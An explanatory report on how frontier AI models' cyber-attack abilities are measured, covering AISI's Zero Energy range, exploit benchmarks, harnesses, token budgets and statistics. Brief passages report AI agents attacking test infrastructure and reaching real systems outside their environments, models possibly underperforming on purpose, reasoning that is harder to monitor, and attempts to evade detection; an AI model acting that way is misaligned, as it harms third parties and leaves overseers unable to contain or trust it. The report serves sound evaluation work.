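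AISI regards the results as a lower bound on what the models can do. A better harness, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent could each improve the results, and AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

AISI tested the models on only one hardened network, and repeating runs does not make up for that. Twelve successes in twelve runs are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably break into Zero Energy, but much weaker evidence that it can break into other networks. If every run relied on the same oversight, one change to the settings might make all twelve fail. A few runs on each of five networks would support broader conclusions than sixty runs on one, although building five networks would take far more work.

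### What a planted route changes

In AISI's earlier ranges, the designers built in a weak path for the models to find. Because they know the attack is possible, they can attribute a failure to the model or its harness rather than to the network. They can also estimate how long an expert would take and divide the route into steps, which made the 32-step scale of The Last Ones possible.

The disadvantage of a planted route is that it contains only what its designers thought of. A model that follows it has shown that it can recognise known weaknesses and link them together, as many real intruders do. But because the network was made vulnerable for the test, the success rate doesn't indicate how often a model would find a way into a network whose owners had tried to secure it.

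Success without a planted route is stronger evidence, because the model has found a route that competent people missed while trying to leave none. Its strength depends on how hard they tried. Zero Energy's builders spent five months on it and had outside help, which makes the result impressive, but the router mistake shows that they still left at least one opening by accident. Such a mistake makes the network less secure than its design, but a model that exploits it is doing what intruders do in real companies, where such mistakes are also accidental.

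A model's failure is harder to interpret when the network may not contain a usable route. Suppose half of all carefully built networks contain one, and a model finds it 90% of the time when it exists. The model would break into 45% of the networks, and about nine in ten of its failures would be on networks with no usable route. A tester who saw only the 45% success rate might underestimate the model's ability to find routes by half.

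If a range has no planted route, failures on it may be hard to interpret until at least one attempt succeeds. Had AISI tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's failures could have meant either that it was too weak or that Zero Energy was secure. The Astra models showed that there was a way in, which made Sol's failures evidence of its own limits.

It also changes what the models have to do. Help Net Security reports that the Astra models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned on different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. They used knowledge of cryptography and of how operating systems and network protocols work internally. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges and takes it as a sign of stronger autonomous problem-solving.

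However, the range could be part of the explanation. A model that can follow a planted route with familiar techniques has little need to invent new ones, so the earlier ranges gave models less reason to do research. Running the older models on Zero Energy and reading their transcripts would help separate the two explanations. GPT-5.6 Sol's transcripts would be a good place to start, because a model can form sensible hypotheses and still fail.

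Now that models have broken into Zero Energy, AISI can study the routes they used. It could close those routes, which would make the range harder, or keep them and score later models on how far they get, which would make the range more like The Last Ones.

### Automated defences and human defenders

Zero Energy improved on The Last Ones by including endpoint protection. It had no security operations centre, the team that watches a network for signs of attack, and no person or AI system responded to incidents. It partly fulfils the plan AISI described in April to work on ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response.

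Automated software and a security team catch different things. Endpoint protection monitors programs and behaviour on individual machines and can block activity it detects as malicious within moments, but an attacker who gets past it may be able to carry on undisturbed. A security team can connect events that look harmless separately, such as an unusual login on one machine and an unexpected connection from another an hour later. It can also disconnect machines, change passwords and look for what else the intruder has done. A model that gets past the software has therefore been tested against only part of a well-run company's defence, and Haigh warned that the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team.

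An attacker can also succeed by being faster than the defenders. AISI describes the task as having to "avoid or outpace" detection and response, and the times in the Zero Energy results help show why speed matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a security team is equally likely to catch an intruder in any given hour and takes 24 hours on average. The chance that the intruder is still free after *T* hours is

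exp(−T/24)

An attack that lasts 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median, would escape detection 53% of the time, and one as fast as its fastest run would escape 80% of the time. An attack that lasts 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median, would escape only 17% of the time. Two models that both solved the range in every completed run could therefore have very different success rates against the same defenders.

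In practice, detection also depends on how conspicuously the intruder behaves. The models had to get past automated protection, but nobody would have removed them for suspicious behaviour that the software didn't block. They might have been less conspicuous if AISI had told them to avoid notice, though their attacks would probably have taken longer. There is some reason to doubt that they would have stayed hidden, since evasion was GPT-6 Astra's weak point in Irregular's isolated tests. Irregular also found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI calls Zero Energy hardened too, and the two results show that evaluators need to describe the defences in detail, because the same word can cover very different levels of protection.

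There is a little evidence that reacting to an attack while it is under way makes it much less likely to succeed. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that attackers' success fell to between 0% and 55% when an automated defender responded by closing ports and changing rules. Alias Robotics sells security products and was promoting this approach, so the numbers need independent confirmation. A defender in a simulation can also cut connections freely, whereas doing so in a working company might stop staff from doing their jobs. A hospital could hardly accept that every time a machine behaved oddly.

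Even if the numbers hold up, they are for software that reacts automatically and can't be used to predict how well people would do. A human team might recognise a deception that the software would miss, or take hours to look at an alert that the software would act on at once.

The Target and HSE cases showed that having a security team does not guarantee a response. A range without responders may be a fairly realistic model of organisations like these, but it is a poor model of an organisation whose staff investigate alerts promptly.

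Adding human defenders to a range would be expensive. Twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median pace would take about 185 hours, and someone would have to monitor the network the whole time, including at night. Defenders would also learn from each run and do better in the next, so the runs would no longer repeat the same test. And people who know an attack is coming are likely to be more alert than they would be on a normal day, so testers would need to mix the attacks with long stretches of normal activity, including false alarms.

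## Tests on real software

AISI builds the networks in its ranges itself. Other testers have models try to exploit accidental flaws in products that people already use, such as browsers, databases and phones. How much a success means depends largely on how much of the attack the testers have already done for the model.

| Benchmark | What the model receives | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
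| ExploitBench | The software, a description of a known flaw, and the patch that fixed it | Trigger the flaw and build an exploit |
| ExploitGym | The software, a description of a known flaw, and an input that triggers it | Turn the input into a working exploit |
| FrontierCyber | A real product and a security goal, such as reading a protected file | Find a way in, build an exploit and reach the goal |

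ExploitBench puts a model roughly in the position of an attacker who reads a newly published patch and tries to exploit the flaw before everyone has installed the fix. FrontierCyber is closer to the search for zero-days. Stanford CRFM's *BountyBench* (2025) separates these skills in another way, with different tasks for detecting, exploiting and patching flaws in 25 open-source systems whose owners pay for bug reports.

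### From a triggering input to an exploit

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) collects 898 flaws from real software. Of these, 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser) and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. To solve a task, the model has to run its own code on the target with privileges it shouldn't have, and retrieve a flag to prove it. With two hours per task and standard defences switched off, Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120. The next best model, GPT-5.4, solved 54.

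To score, a model had to retrieve the flag using the flaw it was given. An AI judge checked this by reading the record of each run that retrieved the flag. Without this check, Mythos Preview would have scored 226 and GPT-5.5 210, a gap of 16 tasks instead of 37. In the runs that failed the check, the model had often come across a more useful flaw nearby. In rarer cases, it concluded that the original flaw was unusable and looked for another.

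A company deciding how urgently to patch a particular flaw needs the lower numbers. The higher numbers are more relevant to anyone worried about break-ins in general, because it makes no difference to the victim which flaw the intruder used.

The judge seems reliable enough for this purpose. Wang and colleagues compared two judges with human labels on 58 runs. The Claude-based judge wrongly accepted 2 of the 28 runs that had used an unrelated flaw. It was the only judge for Mythos Preview, but at that error rate only about five of the model's 157 solutions would be wrong.

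The missing defences matter much more. When Wang and colleagues switched them back on and reran the solved tasks, Mythos Preview's total fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. The best model's success rate across all the tasks therefore fell from 17% to about 5% once the software had its usual protections.

The highest achievable score is unknown, since some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit and Wang and colleagues did not have a working exploit for each one. Across all their experiments, the models solved 239 tasks, or 27%. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI has since reported 42.4% for that model and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of the flaws that no model exploited in May were evidently exploitable. OpenAI set no time limit, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the two-hour results.

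A model may also attack the infrastructure around a test instead of its assigned target. OpenAI's agents compromised another company's systems while running ExploitGym, and OpenAI then used the hardest tasks to build tests for this behaviour. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of these tests and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

### A ladder instead of a pass mark

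Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, argued that a pass-or-fail result hides where a model gets stuck. They took 41 known flaws in V8, left its defences on, and divided the work of exploiting each flaw into 16 checkpoints. Each model had three runs per flaw, of up to 300 turns each.

A program checks every checkpoint, so no AI judge is needed. It uses new random values each round, so an exploit has to work under slightly different conditions each time. In the main experiment, models submitted 429 exploits with hard-coded memory addresses, and none earned credit.

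The checkpoints fall into five stages. One important boundary is V8's sandbox, which is supposed to confine the damage when something goes wrong inside the engine. The table shows how many of the 41 flaws each model took to a given point in at least one of its three runs.

| Point reached | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
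| Gained some control inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Gained some control beyond the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Ran code of its own choosing | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Opus 4.7 never got past the sandbox, but it would have looked about two-thirds as capable as Mythos Preview if the test had stopped once a model triggered the flaw. Defenders can learn from the full test that the sandbox stopped most of these models and that Mythos Preview could often get through it.

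Mythos Preview's runs cost an average of $204, so its 123 runs would have cost about $25,000, or roughly $1,400 for each of the 18 flaws it fully exploited. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for such a flaw. A bounty isn't the same as a labour cost, but the comparison suggests the model was already cheap for this kind of work.

The results also show that scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare. In ExploitGym, with defences on, Mythos Preview solved 17 of the 185 V8 tasks, or 9%. In ExploitBench, it fully exploited 44% of the V8 flaws, but the flaws were different, and the model could read the patch and had three runs.

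By September, OpenAI was reporting ExploitBench scores of 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for GPT-6 Astra. The percentage on the benchmark's leaderboard is the average share of 16 checkpoints that a model reaches, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Mythos Preview had averaged 9.55 checkpoints, or about 60%, without hints, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*.

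This average brings back some of the vagueness the ladder was meant to remove. Nine of the 16 checkpoints come before the model escapes the sandbox, so a model that never escaped could score 56%, and one that escaped but never completed the final stage could score 87.5%. If OpenAI used the leaderboard's measure, GPT-5.6 Sol's 78.5% doesn't show how often it took full control. The 100% is clearer because it requires every checkpoint on every flaw.

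The 41 flaws were public, and OpenAI worried that models had seen them in training, so it built a second version from 20 V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. GPT-6 Astra achieved code execution 39.0% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so 5.5% of the time, or 11.5% under looser limits. GPT-6 Astra's drop from 100% to 39% may partly reflect memorisation of the earlier flaws, but the new version also included official Chrome releases as targets, and some of its flaws may not allow code execution.

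There is also evidence that models do more than repeat known exploits. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which Mythos Preview carried out a plan that Lee and another expert had once discussed privately and dismissed as too complex. Nothing about the technique was public.

### FrontierCyber: a goal without an answer key

In all these tests, somebody had already found the flaw. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* instead tests models on real systems without starting from a known flaw. Irregular sets up a copy of a phone, a database, a web service or another real system under its own control, and gives the model a goal and a starting position. In one challenge, the model controls an ordinary phone app with no special permissions and has to obtain a file from the phone's Downloads folder. Irregular plants no flaw and doesn't tell the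 model where to look.

A success can matter outside the test, because a flaw in the current version of a popular product affects everyone who uses it. But as with AISI's Zero Energy range, a model may fail because the target has no usable way in. Some challenges use older versions with known flaws, so solving a challenge doesn't necessarily mean finding a zero-day. Although Irregular labels each challenge as one kind or the other, its published totals for GPT-6 Astra don't separate them.

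Before any model runs, Irregular estimates how hard each challenge is and labels it Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite. It considers how much of the code the model can see, how closely other researchers have examined the product, how often people have found flaws in it, how many steps an attack would probably need, and how strong the defences are. For a phone, it starts from the score of the most similar piece of software and adjusts it. This lets Irregular include challenges across a wide range of difficulty without solving them first.

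Many runs end before the model reaches its goal, so Irregular places markers in the system to show how far the model got. For example, a phone's browser shouldn't be able to find out which other apps are installed. Irregular installs an app with a unique name, and if that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past one of the browser's restrictions. It may have found a new flaw even if it never reaches its goal.

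Markers miss progress along routes where nobody thought to put one. Some also depend on what the model writes down. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, partly because Astra solves problems in fewer written steps. Such a model could make the same progress as an older one and leave less evidence.

A program confirms full solutions by checking for a hidden flag or other secret value that appears only when the model achieves the goal. Any route counts, so Irregular, unlike Wang and colleagues, doesn't need a judge to check which flaw the model used. Human experts assess partial solutions, with help from an AI scoring agent that Irregular calibrates against the experts' grades. This gives credit for real findings that a flag check would miss, but two experts could easily disagree about how close an unfinished attack was to working.

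Finally, Irregular ties each evaluation to a *snapshot*, a dated record of the challenges, software versions, goals, starting conditions and scoring rules. Without one, a new model might score higher only because a product had become easier to attack since the last test.

Attackers can learn more about a piece of software even after testers freeze the version they use. A flaw that was secret in June may be public by September, and a model tested then could look it up or recall it from its training data. Irregular therefore says that testers should compare models only on the same snapshot and at the same time. To measure progress over a year, testers would have to rerun older models alongside new ones, which is expensive and becomes impossible once a developer withdraws a model.

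### When the difficulty labels are wrong

The difficulty labels are the weakest part of this design. The designers of a planted flaw know what a solution requires, whereas Irregular has to predict it. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* calls the difficulty score a guess, and Irregular's assessment of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 suggests that the guesses were not very good. The assessment covered 226 challenges:

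| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

The Easy, Medium and Hard labels don't seem to match how difficult the challenges are for models. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well at all three levels, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. The nine-point difference between Astra's Medium and Hard scores could be chance, but if the challenges became much harder from Easy to Hard, at least one of the models' success rates should have fallen steadily.

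Even random mistakes in the labels would make a model look worse at easy challenges and better at hard ones than it is. Suppose a model can solve 90% of the truly easy challenges and 10% of the truly hard ones. If testers mislabel 30% of each group, the model will appear to solve 66% of the easy challenges and 34% of the hard ones.

The mistakes may also be systematic. Irregular's criteria are sensible for predicting how long a human researcher would need, but a model can quickly read a huge amount of unfamiliar code and then fail at something a person would find simple. A heavily studied product might be easier for a model than the criteria suggest, because so much has been written about how it works.

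The comparison between the two models is still valid despite these problems, because both were tested on the same snapshot and the increase from 34 solved challenges to 86 doesn't depend on the difficulty labels. The labels do affect claims about how advanced a model is, such as the claim that GPT-6 Astra can solve 39% of hard problems. Irregular measures a model's capability by the highest difficulty level it can reach, so it needs the labels to be right.

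The zeros in the Elite row are also weaker evidence than they look. If the percentages are shares of challenges solved, GPT-5.6 Sol could have solved 34 challenges only if the other three groups contained at least about 195, leaving at most about 30 Elite challenges. A model with a 5% chance of solving each one would fail all 30 about a fifth of the time.

Irregular allows for errors in its forecasts by comparing them with the models' actual results and adjusting them. This should improve the labels, but it can become circular. If testers move a challenge out of the Hard group because models solved it, models will do badly on the remaining Hard challenges by definition. Irregular could avoid this by adjusting the labels with one set of models and testing the labels on another. It could also ask human experts to attempt a sample of the challenges, though some challenges might take them weeks.

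### What an average would hide

Irregular also tested the two models on the set of isolated tasks in network attack, exploitation and evasion, and on its *CyScenarioBench*, whose scenarios are closer to a cyber range than to a test on real products.

To create a scenario, Irregular studies a real incident, maps the attacker's choices as a tree of possible routes, and builds a new environment in which a model faces similar choices. The environment may include monitoring tools that react to the model and simulated employees, some easier to deceive than others. In some scenarios, the model must find login details in a recorded meeting. Irregular acknowledges that the scenarios can't fully reproduce the complexity of a real organisation, and that its tools for measuring how errors build up over a long attack are still crude.

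GPT-6 Astra's average success rate in these ten scenarios was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it succeeded at least once in nine of them. If it had the same number of attempts at each scenario, it succeeded about two-thirds of the time in those nine. A criminal with many possible victims could tolerate failing in the remaining third of attempts, but that failure rate would be a serious problem for a spy with one chance at one target.

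In the isolated tasks, the evasion score hardly changed, at 52% compared with 51%. Irregular says GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 tasks at least once. It averaged 100% in the other two areas, so the two tasks it never solved must have been evasion tasks.

The model got much better at attacking real software and completing long scenarios, but no better at hiding. A simple average of the three areas would have risen from 77% to 84%, which would look like modest progress in all of them. A company could reasonably infer that it should worry more about unknown flaws in its software, and that its monitoring was still nearly as useful against this model as before. The evidence about monitoring is thin because there were few evasion tasks.

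FrontierCyber doesn't yet include alarms or monitoring, which Irregular lists as possible additions to the benchmark. The 86 solved challenges therefore don't show whether the model could have carried out the same attacks unnoticed.

Irregular is a contractor to AI developers and did this assessment with OpenAI, so it has an interest in keeping such clients. It isn't obvious which result OpenAI would have preferred, because a big jump in ability would help sell the model but also make it harder to release. Irregular also has an interest in showing that its new benchmark can detect a difference that older tests miss. Outsiders can't easily check the results, because neither the scenarios nor the details of the unpatched flaws are public.

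In the solved challenges, GPT-6 Astra found a zero-day in a widely used database system that let it run commands on the server. The flaw was still present in the latest release. The model also took control of a process in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, so a real attacker would also have needed to escape the sandbox.

Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but that its abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. OpenAI's own tests, which human experts led, seem to contradict the conclusion about hardened targets, because the model broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. OpenAI cited this work when it placed the model at its Critical threshold for cyber capability. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*,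 the first success took 29 hours, on a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of its normal protections. The model needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

The two sets of results may be compatible, because the targets were probably different and hardened to different degrees. OpenAI's experts could also notice a problem with the browser and continue with a corrected version, whereas a FrontierCyber run has fixed starting conditions and limits. OpenAI's result shows that the model can break through a hardened browser's defences at least once, but it doesn't provide a success rate. On FrontierCyber, the success rate for fully hardened targets is still zero.

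## How the conditions of a run change the score

Irregular's and OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest that a score on a cyber test depends on the model, the harness around it, its budget of text, time or money, and the *protocol*. The protocol is the set of rules for the test, such as what the testers tell the model, how many attempts they allow and what they count as a success.

*Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to show its full ability. Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is, which is dangerous if a developer is deciding whether to release it. Testers can also overestimate a model by crediting it with work that the harness did.

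### The harness

In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) measured how much of one result came from the harness. They used a model with 1.2 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. The target was a program of about 550 lines in which they had planted nine flaws of different kinds and some safe code that looked dangerous.

The full pipeline found all nine flaws. In it, several copies of the model read the code in different roles. The researchers also built parts of the pipeline by hand, including a pattern matcher for common programming mistakes and a collection of test inputs. A standard debugging tool detected when an input made the program mishandle its memory.

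The researchers then switched off the hand-built parts, ran the same model on the same program, and scored it in two ways. For crash verification, the model had to write an input that made the program fail, which it did for none of the nine flaws. For the easier measure, it only had to cite the faulty line, which it did for two. The model, harness and target were the same for both scores, so the difference comes entirely from the scoring rule.

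The score of 9 out of 9 means little by itself, because the researchers had revised the pipeline over five versions against these same nine flaws. The gap between the two configurations is more informative. According to their breakdown, another component had already found the only flaw credited to the model in the full pipeline. But Riegler and colleagues tested only one target and one tiny model, and a leading model might need much less help.

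For stronger models, they cite a 2026 study by Liu and colleagues, in which the same model's pass rate on a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks ranged from 20% to 80% across publicly ranked harnesses. These were general computing tasks, though, and other things may have varied too, because different teams had built and submitted the harnesses. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, also found large differences between harnesses on a public leaderboard, Terminal-Bench 2.0. It warned against attributing all differences in score to the harness, because newer models often scored more than 10% higher in the same one.

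Controlled comparisons have found smaller effects. *HarnessFlow* (2026) kept the model, tools and limits the same on six benchmarks, and its automatically designed harness beat three others by averages of about 4, 5 and 11 percentage points. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), DeepSeek's own harness solved 21 of 45 hard coding tasks, the same number as a first run of the same model in Anthropic's Claude Code. The harnesses differed more in the average number of model calls per task, which ranged from 88 to 141, so a harness that makes more calls could run out first under a tight budget.

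The most likely explanation is that a bad harness can greatly lower a score, while scores from competent harnesses differ by only a few points, or perhaps ten. But most of this evidence comes from ordinary programming tasks. The differences could be larger in long attacks, which depend heavily on the memory and error recovery that harnesses provide.

Even modest differences can change which model comes first. *CheckerBench* (2026), which has agents write tools that find flaws in code, tested 21 combinations of model and harness. No single harness was best for every model, and the top model changed with the harness. A comparison that gives every model the same harness is therefore not necessarily fair. Testers who want to know how dangerous a model could become should try to find the best harness for it, because a serious attacker would do so. Testers who want to track progress over time also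 need a fixed harness, or they will mistake improvements in the harness for improvements in the models.

A developer's tests show only the capabilities that the developer's own elicitation brought out. Riegler and colleagues point out that someone with a better harness or more computing power can exceed the result, and that a model may deliberately underperform when tested. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) offers some reassurance, since a single harness matched or exceeded published scores, within the margin of error, for 61 of 66 pairs of model and benchmark. But two ordinary harnesses can produce similar scores that are both well below what a specialised one would achieve.

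### The budget

AISI and Irregular tested the effect of budgets directly by giving models 10 to 50 times as many tokens or turns as evaluators usually allow. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes runs of up to 50 million tokens at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. That much text doesn't fit in a model's context window, so AISI used a tool that condensed the earlier part of each run.

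About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Overall, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, which can be written as

p(B) = a + b × log₂(B)

where *p* is the success rate, *B* the token budget, *a* a constant and *b* the gain per doubling. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, at 5.4 points each. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million. The pattern has to end somewhere, since no success rate can exceed 100%.

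A token cap affects long tasks most. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs scales with the time a skilled person would need, raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's 20-hour corporate network attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens. If AISI had stopped its runs at 10 million, it would have reported that no model could finish the attack.

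For the strongest models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased AISI's estimate of the 80% time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The 14-hour figure is rough because the longest task in the suite takes an expert only 12 hours. Progress also appears faster at the higher budget. The trend across models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

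To see whether a budget is large enough, testers can check whether the success rate is still rising when the runs end. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured this as

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2)

where *y* is the score in percentage points. The result is the gain that a tenfold larger budget would bring if the score kept rising at the rate seen over the last doubling. McFadyen and colleagues, who are at AISI, treated anything below one point as a plateau. On 71 isolated cyber tasks, all ten models they examined were still improving at 50 million tokens.

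That test is so sensitive that, with 71 tasks and five runs of each, two successes in the second half of the budget would count as continued improvement. "Still improving" therefore doesn't mean that a much higher score is within reach. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low score and a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview at a high one.

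More tokens don't help on every task. On a set of difficult medical questions, raising the budget from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added 0.3 points. AISI suspects that extra effort helps most where an agent can check its own work. Agents can usually do this when hacking, because an exploit either works or fails.

### Why a capped score is a floor

Suppose a tester stops every run at 2.5 million tokens. A run that succeeded at 2 million would also have succeeded under a cap of 50 million. A run that the tester stopped before it succeeded might have succeeded at 3 million, or never. Raising the cap can therefore add successes but can't remove any. Statisticians call the stopped runs *censored*, like patients who are still alive when a medical study ends.

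A model's score under a token cap is a lower bound on what it would score with the same harness and more tokens. This assumes that the model behaves the same way under both caps, and the measured score still has sampling error.

*OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that AISI said its Zero Energy results "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for the network AISI tested, but the results aren't a floor for attacks on real companies, where a security team might respond and the models wouldn't get the same accidental head start.

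Even a poor criminal could afford far more than AISI's usual cap of 2.5 million tokens. At 50 million tokens, AISI's runs on isolated tasks cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing at both low and high budgets to measure what poorly resourced and rich attackers could each do.

Irregular proposes dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. The result depends on the spending cap for each attempt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tester makes 20 attempts at a task. With a cap of $5, one succeeds just before the cap, and the cost per success is about $100. With a cap of $20, ten succeed at an average of $12 and ten fail at $20, so the cost per success falls to $32. With a cap of $100, two more succeed at $60 each, but the other eight fail at $100 each, and the cost per success rises to about $87.

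AISI suggests that evaluators look for the budget at which this cost is lowest. That is a good way to estimate what an attack would cost, but it would hide the two late successes in the example, which an intelligence service with one valuable target might be willing to pay for. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) is more informative because it compares security agents at several fixed cost levels, so readers can choose the level that fits the attacker they have in mind.

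### Attempts and feedback

Two tests with the same token budget can still differ in how many answers a model may submit and whether it gets feedback on them. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions per run. On the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, repeated submissions raised scores by 6 to 17 points over the first submission. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, the gain was 25 points with feedback on whether each answer was right and 9 points without it.

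In AISI's cyber tests, the models found out whether they had succeeded. This is fairly realistic, because an intruder can generally tell whether a break-in worked. Unlimited tries are less realistic when each one might alert the victim.

### Why testers switch off the safeguards

Developers limit misuse of a public model with *safeguards*, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts. If testers left these on, they could not easily tell a model that cannot write an exploit from one that refuses to. Developers can also change filters from week to week, and attackers may find ways around them. A capability test with the safeguards off shows which capabilities the safeguards need to block.

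Such a result doesn't show how often someone using the public version would succeed, which depends on both the model's skill and how often the safeguards stop the attack. A long attack gives the safeguards many chances to stop it. In a hypothetical attack where each of 200 turns had an independent 1% chance of triggering a block, only about 13% of attempts would finish unblocked, even with a model that never made a mistake. An attacker who learned what triggers the block would do better.

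The Zero Energy results don't show how well the safeguards would work. AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards separately from its capabilities, and a reader needs both results to judge the public version. For a model with downloadable weights, the score without safeguards better reflects what an attacker could do, because nobody can stop the attacker from removing the safeguards.

### What ten or twelve runs can establish

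Agents make different choices each time they run, so a success rate from a few runs is only an estimate. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the result. The exact version, the Clopper–Pearson interval, uses the binomial distribution directly.

For 3 successes in 10 runs, the lower end is the true rate at which a model would have only a 2.5% chance of three or more successes. That rate is 6.7%. The upper end is the rate at which it would have only a 2.5% chance of three or fewer, which is 65.2%. When every run succeeds, the upper end is 100% and the lower end is easy to work out. For 12 out of 12 it solves

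p¹² = 0.025

which gives a *p* of about 73.5%.

| Result | Success rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, later version, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

On The Last Ones, the completion rate doubled between the two versions of Mythos Preview, from 3 of 10 runs to 6 of 10. The intervals overlap a great deal, but that doesn't rule out a real difference, so it is better to compare the results directly. If the versions were equally good, chance would split the nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time, so these runs can't establish an improvement by themselves. The later version may well be better, though. AISI also reports that it completed the industrial range, Cooling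 Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts after the first version had failed there.

Testers would need roughly 40 to 50 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 30% from one of 60%. AISI paid about $85 for a full-length run of Claude Opus 4.6, and at that price 90 runs would cost under $8,000. That is a small expense compared with the five months AISI spent building Zero Energy, although a newer model may cost more per run.

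The Zero Energy results distinguish the Astra models from GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt. Even two failures by Sol would be fairly strong evidence of a difference. If 12 successes and 2 failures were assigned at random to 14 runs, both failures would fall on Sol's two runs only once in 91 times. The success rates don't show whether the two Astra models differ from each other. A model with a true success rate of 80% would succeed 12 times in a row about 7% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra could be less reliable than its perfect record suggests.

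These intervals cover chance variation between repeated runs, but not how the score might change on a different network. For its suite of isolated tasks, AISI accounts for variation in both the tasks and the runs by *bootstrapping*. It randomly resamples them 1,000 times, recalculates the time horizon each time, and reports the spread of the results. A test with a single range can't use this method to estimate variation between networks, because it has only one network to sample.

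The number of runs can also change along a single curve. In AISI's April chart of progress on The Last Ones, the results for Claude Opus 4.5 are averages of 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only 5 from there to 100 million. The evidence is therefore thinnest at the high budgets where the longest attacks succeed. The shaded bands show the range from the worst run to the best, not confidence intervals. By contrast, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) marks 95% intervals on its chart of exploit-development scores for Kimi K3, an open-weight model, and the models compared with it.

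Published scores for one model can also differ between reports. In April, AISI reported a 73% success rate for Mythos Preview on expert-level tasks, while The Decoder later reported 68.6% from AISI's comparison with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs in one AISI report and 3 of 10 in another. Differences this small may come from extra runs, a new version of the model or a change in the tasks, and readers can't tell which unless evaluators publish those details.

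### Isolation and checks on success

In 2026, AI agents being tested at several organisations reached real systems outside their test environments. A test protocol should therefore include isolating the test and checking how the agent obtained each success. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute tightened its controls on internet access, introduced monitoring during runs and reconsidered how it designs its tests.

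Cutting off internet access can also change the score. According to Mathur, AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access. This denied the models a resource that real attackers have, but it also kept them from looking up answers.

Scoring mistakes can matter just as much. An early version of Riegler and colleagues' pipeline reported finding 100% of the flaws because the scoring software was reading the answers from comments in the program. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that after the maintainers of Terminal-Bench repaired faulty tasks and checkers, the average pass rate on one task rose from 5% to 80%. On another it fell from 53% to 37%, because the old checker had accepted wrong answers. Anyone who compared a new model on the repaired version with an old model on the original could have mistaken the effect of the repairs for progress.

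### What a report has to state

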